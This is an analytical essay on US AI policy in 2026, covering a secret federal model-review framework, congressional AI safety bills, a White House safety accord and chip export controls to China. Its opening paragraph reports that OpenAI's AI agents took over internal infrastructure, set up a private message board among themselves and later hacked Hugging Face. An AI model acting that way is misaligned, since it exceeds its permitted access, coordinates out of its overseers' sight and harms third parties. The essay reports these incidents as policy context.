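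The rule may have a reasonable purpose, because testing a nearly finished model means testing what the public will get. British testers had been unable to do that properly with GPT-5.5. But internal use was already causing problems, and that same week OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had taken over some of its internal infrastructure and set up a message board to communicate with each other. This happened several weeks before OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept training and evaluating the models after discovering the takeover. A framework that begins just before public release would miss such incidents.

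Critics and supporters of regulation both disliked the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is sceptical of AI regulation, accepted that the government might have good reason to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. This distinction is sensible because publishing the test questions could help developers train models to pass, whereas publishing the definitions and deadlines would not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said rules can restrain companies only if outsiders know what the rules are.

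Hashim agreed with both, and added that the government lacked much of the necessary expertise and would benefit from outside criticism. His title overstates his case, because the companies that signed up know the rules and a secret procedure could still catch a dangerous model. But nobody outside could tell whether it had, or whether officials were treating rival companies alike. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed freedom of information requests for the text, and a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner demanded access.

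### A law from Congress

Publication would not have satisfied Hashim. He cited Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who argued that secrecy would remain the default as long as the White House held the power to regulate AI. Hashim concluded that Congress had to bring that power under legislative control.

Hashim had already examined a bill that would do much of this, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June. In Transformer, Hashim called it "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet". The bill would establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year, about ten times its existing budget, and require developers to disclose safety information, as laws in California and New York do.

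Hashim thought the best part of the draft was its system of audits. CAISI would license independent auditors, and every frontier developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company was following its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. If it was not, the auditor would recommend what to do instead, but the draft did not require the company to follow the recommendations. An aide to Trahan told Hashim that the introduced version would, and Hashim thought that, if true, this would make it an extremely strong bill.

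In return, the draft would have preempted state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate their "deployment". The two are hard to separate, since a rule on how a company trains a chatbot to respond to children could count as either. Hashim warned that the draft might override some child safety laws without an adequate federal replacement. States would also have lost the ability to tighten their own frontier safety rules, and Congress had not yet passed any.

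Leicht thought the trade worthwhile because building a capable federal regulator takes time, and waiting for a friendlier Congress would waste that time. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the draft. Hashim set out both sides without clearly choosing one. He had been firmer in an earlier column, *A deal not worth making*, where he proposed exchanging federal rules on transparency and perhaps testing for preemption on "just those issues", and told safety advocates that they were negotiating from strength. The Obernolte-Trahan draft included more on audits than he had asked for, but also broader preemption than he had proposed.

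He also doubted that it would pass, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. His forecast remained correct through the autumn. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Hashim's colleague Irwin (2026) found little progress in early September. A month later, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a separate proposal from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar still looked far from a deal.

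In November Trahan released an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had worked on with Obernolte. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. It also covers catastrophic risks from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. Letting states exceed the minimum addresses the complaint that they could not tighten their rules, but it also removes most of what Republicans stood to gain. Some senior Republicans had thought even the June draft preempted too little.

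### The White House Accord

Eleven days after Hashim accused Trump of doing nothing, the president published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits are to be independent, and the commitments include protections against AI systems gaining unauthorised access, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person oversight board.

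Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). A company that writes the standard for its own audit can make that standard easy to meet.

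By the measures Hashim used in August, the Accord improves on the review framework because anyone can read it, but it has no more legal force. It gives some support to his inevitability thesis, since the president was sponsoring safety commitments two weeks after dismissing AI fears as a conspiracy. The administration also turned to risks beyond hacking, as Hashim had predicted in June. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked the official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. In that issue's main column, Hashim argued that public opinion had made preemption without an equivalent federal standard "untenable".

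## Chip exports to China

Export controls are the strictest of these instruments. A company can decline CAISI's tests or stay out of the June 2026 order, but knowingly shipping a controlled chip to China without a licence is a crime. Hashim supports the controls and has mainly objected to the exceptions Trump has granted for money.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that drafted the reporting rule under the Biden order, decides which chips need an export licence and rules on the applications. A Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's chips using American technology, so US law covers the chips wherever Nvidia sells them.

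The main test uses a score called total processing performance. BIS multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The limit is 4,800, so the A100 needs a licence. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet the limits on sales to China, scores 2,368, and the H200 scores about 15,800.

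That score is a good guide to how fast a chip can train a model. Running a finished model (inference) depends more on memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters for each new word or piece of a word. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked beside the processor, speeds this up. An H20 can read about 4 trillion bytes a second, so it can read a 50-gigabyte model about 80 times a second and produce at most about 80 words or pieces of words a second for a single user. The H100, a far more powerful processor that the rules keep out of China, has slower memory and would produce about 67. A chip can therefore fall well under the rules' processing limit and still be excellent for inference.

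### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that both processed data quickly and exchanged it quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed only the connections and sold the resulting chips, including the H800, in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 512 H800s to train R1, the model that made it famous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In December 2024, BIS also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

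In January 2025, as Biden was leaving office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

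Policy on particular chips changed faster. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Trump granted Nvidia a licence in return for 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December he agreed to sales of the H200 for a 25% fee. The H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20 by the government's score. Nvidia would route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect the fee as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

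Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Yet Kessler had pressured staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

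Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. It announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Two days later a new rule took effect against remote access, in which a Chinese company rents American chips in another country's data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing above a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

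BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen this before. It suggests the White House had lost some confidence in the bureau.

### Hashim's case against the H20 deal

In *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*, Hashim (2025) argued that Trump was giving up a security advantage for a small payment. He began by quoting DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was not money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". Nvidia could still legally sell the H20 at the time, so the remark shows that the limits on stronger chips were hurting DeepSeek, not that China needed the H20.

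Hashim had more direct evidence for that. Chinese cloud companies reportedly expected the H20 ban to delay the release of DeepSeek's next model, and The Economist had found that a shortage of inference chips was limiting the growth of China's AI industry. Both reports are consistent with the H20's strength in memory.

He then argued that the administration was contradicting its own Action Plan, published less than three weeks earlier, which says that denying adversaries advanced computing power is a matter of national security. The same officials had considered the H20 powerful enough to ban in April, so it would be hard for them to argue that it was too weak to count as advanced.

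Hashim also wrote that the deal "may well be illegal", because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia had to pay to get a licence, which weakens any defence the government could argue on the grounds that the payment was voluntary and so not a tax. In practice, it is hard to find anyone who would sue, since Nvidia wanted the deal. The 25% fee on the H200 seems designed to avoid the constitutional problem, because the government collects it when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, before Nvidia exports them.

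The payment was small. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had suggested that the company could sell $15 billion of H20s to China, which would have made the government's 15% share $2.25 billion. But Chinese authorities discouraged purchases, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, of which the government's share would have been $7.5 million. The deal was therefore worth even less to the Treasury than Hashim thought, but it also gave China much less computing power than he feared.

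Hashim acknowledged that the column's argument depends on when transformative AI arrives. He believed that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had influenced the decision because Sacks did not expect transformative AI soon. If Sacks was right, Hashim wrote, export controls "may indeed not make much sense", since the economic case for them is weak. But if Sacks was wrong, lifting them could let China reach artificial general intelligence first. Hashim also granted that people can debate whether slowing Chinese AI is good at all, and based his argument on the Trump administration's wish to slow it. So the column makes a convincing case that Trump's policy was inconsistent, but not an independent case for the controls.

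### Huawei's memory shortage

In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly banned companies from buying one of Nvidia's weaker chips, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, announced three years of new products. Sacks concluded that "China is not desperate for our chips." In Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*, Hashim replied that the announcements were mostly marketing, because Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

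Huawei had been using foreign memory, mainly from Samsung, stockpiled before the 2024 restrictions. Huawei now promised to use its own memory, which Hashim presumed the Chinese company CXMT would make. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected CXMT to produce enough memory in 2026 for up to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. But Huawei was promising a single cluster with more than 520,000 of a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT, in the same year.

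A full year of CXMT's output would supply enough memory for about 267,000 950DTs, or roughly half of that cluster, with none left for other customers. Without adjusting for the newer chip's larger memory, the share would be 58%. Each 950DT has 144 gigabytes, compared with 128 for each 910C.

This is good evidence that Huawei could not deliver its largest product on schedule using only Chinese memory, but weaker evidence about Chinese computing as a whole. Huawei still had some of its stockpile, the CXMT figure was an outside forecast, and Huawei can also sell the cluster's 8,192-chip units separately. Hashim's best support was that China's negotiators were asking Washington to relax the controls on HBM. A government with plenty of memory would have little reason to use its bargaining power on that.

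The best check on the forecast would be a count of the chips that Huawei has since delivered with Chinese memory. The indirect signs are mixed. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, August 2026) described homemade chips as cornering the Chinese market. But domestic companies can dominate a market that shuts out most foreign chips even if they don't make many. China's best models also still seem to depend on Nvidia. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, a newer generation of chips that the United States has never allowed into China.

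### The case for selling

Sacks and Huang's argument that exports keep China dependent on American chips is better than the claim that China doesn't need them. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving to another system is slow and expensive. If Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, Washington can cut off their supply in a crisis, and Huawei loses the sales that would pay for its next generation of chips. A ban gives Huawei a protected home market, from which it can later sell to the rest of the world. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, defined winning the AI race as "market share".

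Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in a year, according to Technopolis News. But Nvidia's Colette Kress said a backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for the loss. As long as Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, a ban on sales to China mostly changes who gets the chips.

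Hashim answered Huang in Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. On Patel's podcast, Huang had said that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better, but that Huawei had made the computing power to train a model like Mythos "abundantly available in China". Hashim told him to "pick one", arguing that if Huawei's chips are competitive, Nvidia isn't missing a huge market, and if they are worse, selling Nvidia's chips there will speed up Chinese AI.

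The two claims are easier to reconcile than Hashim allowed. Huawei's chips could be good enough to train a strong model, though at greater cost, while buyers still prefer Nvidia's. In that case a ban would cost Nvidia a lot and slow China only a little. The size of that slowdown is what matters, and Hashim's column gives an estimate. He put the American advantage in computing power at around tenfold, and wrote that this translates into a lead of about seven months in what models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute found a broadly consistent gap, with open-weight models, including recent Chinese ones, four to seven months behind the best models on hacking tasks.

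Seven months is a short lead for such a large advantage in computing, but Hashim argued that it is still critical because it gives the government and companies time to fix their systems before others have a model that can attack them. He added that this holds even if China is not hostile, since Chinese companies tend to release open-weight models, which any attacker could use. This argument is stronger than the one he made in 2025 because it relies on abilities that Mythos had already demonstrated, and so depends less on when artificial general intelligence arrives.

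Hashim also accepted in Transformer's column that there are good arguments for selling China chips no better than Huawei's best, a concession that fits awkwardly with the earlier one. In August 2025, the H20 was well below that standard in raw processing, because Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about five times as many operations a second. But the H20 had faster memory, and Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand. Whether the concession covers the H20 depends on which of these facts counts for more. The H200 was ahead of the 910C in both processing and memory, so by this standard Trump should not have approved it.

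### Smuggled chips and refused chips

Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia had removed Huang in November and then reinstated him.

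Smuggling supports Hashim's view that Chinese companies badly want these chips, since they would not take the legal risk for something Huawei could sell them. It also makes the controls weaker in practice than on paper. But some of the banned chips behind Chinese models may not have been smuggled. An export lawyer quoted by Technopolis News thought that some of the training might have happened in data centres outside China. The November rule deals with that route, but Morrison Foerster thinks the rule's claims about whether past arrangements were legal could be challenged.

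The Chinese government has been much less eager for Nvidia's chips than the buyers who get them from smugglers. It refused most H200 deliveries for months, then began letting in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

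That is a problem for Hashim's reading of the September 2025 announcements. He agreed with SemiAnalysis that China might be pretending not to need the H20 to get something more powerful. He also warned that the White House's plan to make China dependent on American technology would lead to sales of stronger chips, and he was right: Trump approved the H200 three months later. But if China had been bluffing, it should have welcomed the H200.

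The refusals are a worse problem for Sacks. He was right that the Chinese government, at least, was not desperate for American chips. But the United States cannot make China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in, and Beijing was refusing them to avoid that dependence.

### Slowing China and negotiating with it

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that Axios said had "erased America's AI lead". Hashim disagreed in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, pointing out that Moonshot itself did not place the model at the frontier. He thought Moonshot had almost certainly trained it on American chips and had probably relied in part on distillation, training a model on another model's answers. He wanted Washington to enforce its chip controls properly and crack down on distillation, but wrote that the "ultimate goal" should be an agreement between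 the US and China.

Congress is close to adopting much of the enforcement he wanted. Three bills on chips were set to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
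- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location of advanced chips they ship abroad, or monitor their inventories.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls.

A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill. This time Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed, approved them on the day of Huang's hearing. The final text was due within days.

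Hashim's two aims can support each other. A country that is ahead has something to offer in negotiations, and a system for tracking chips could later help each government check that the other is keeping to an agreement. China also has its own reasons to want an agreement, since neither government would gain from a powerful hacking model that anyone can download. Reuters had reported that Beijing was considering restrictions on models with advanced abilities, and Hashim noted that Xi Jinping had just spoken about the need to tackle AI risks, including loss of control.

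But a Chinese negotiator would know that the United States was trying to keep China behind, and could reasonably suspect that an agreement was meant to make the gap permanent. China might prefer to wait until it had caught up. The controls also lose value in negotiations over time, because they push China to build its own chip industry. Hashim does not say which controls Washington should be willing to lift, or what it should ask for in return.

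The US may not have to lift any chip export controls to get a narrow agreement. Each country could promise not to publish the weights of models with dangerous hacking abilities, and Hashim expected China to stop publishing them anyway. China would have to concede much more in an agreement that limited how fast either country develops AI, which would be closer to the binding restraints Hashim called for after the Paris summit. More chips would be an obvious offer in return. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, Trump could not offer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.
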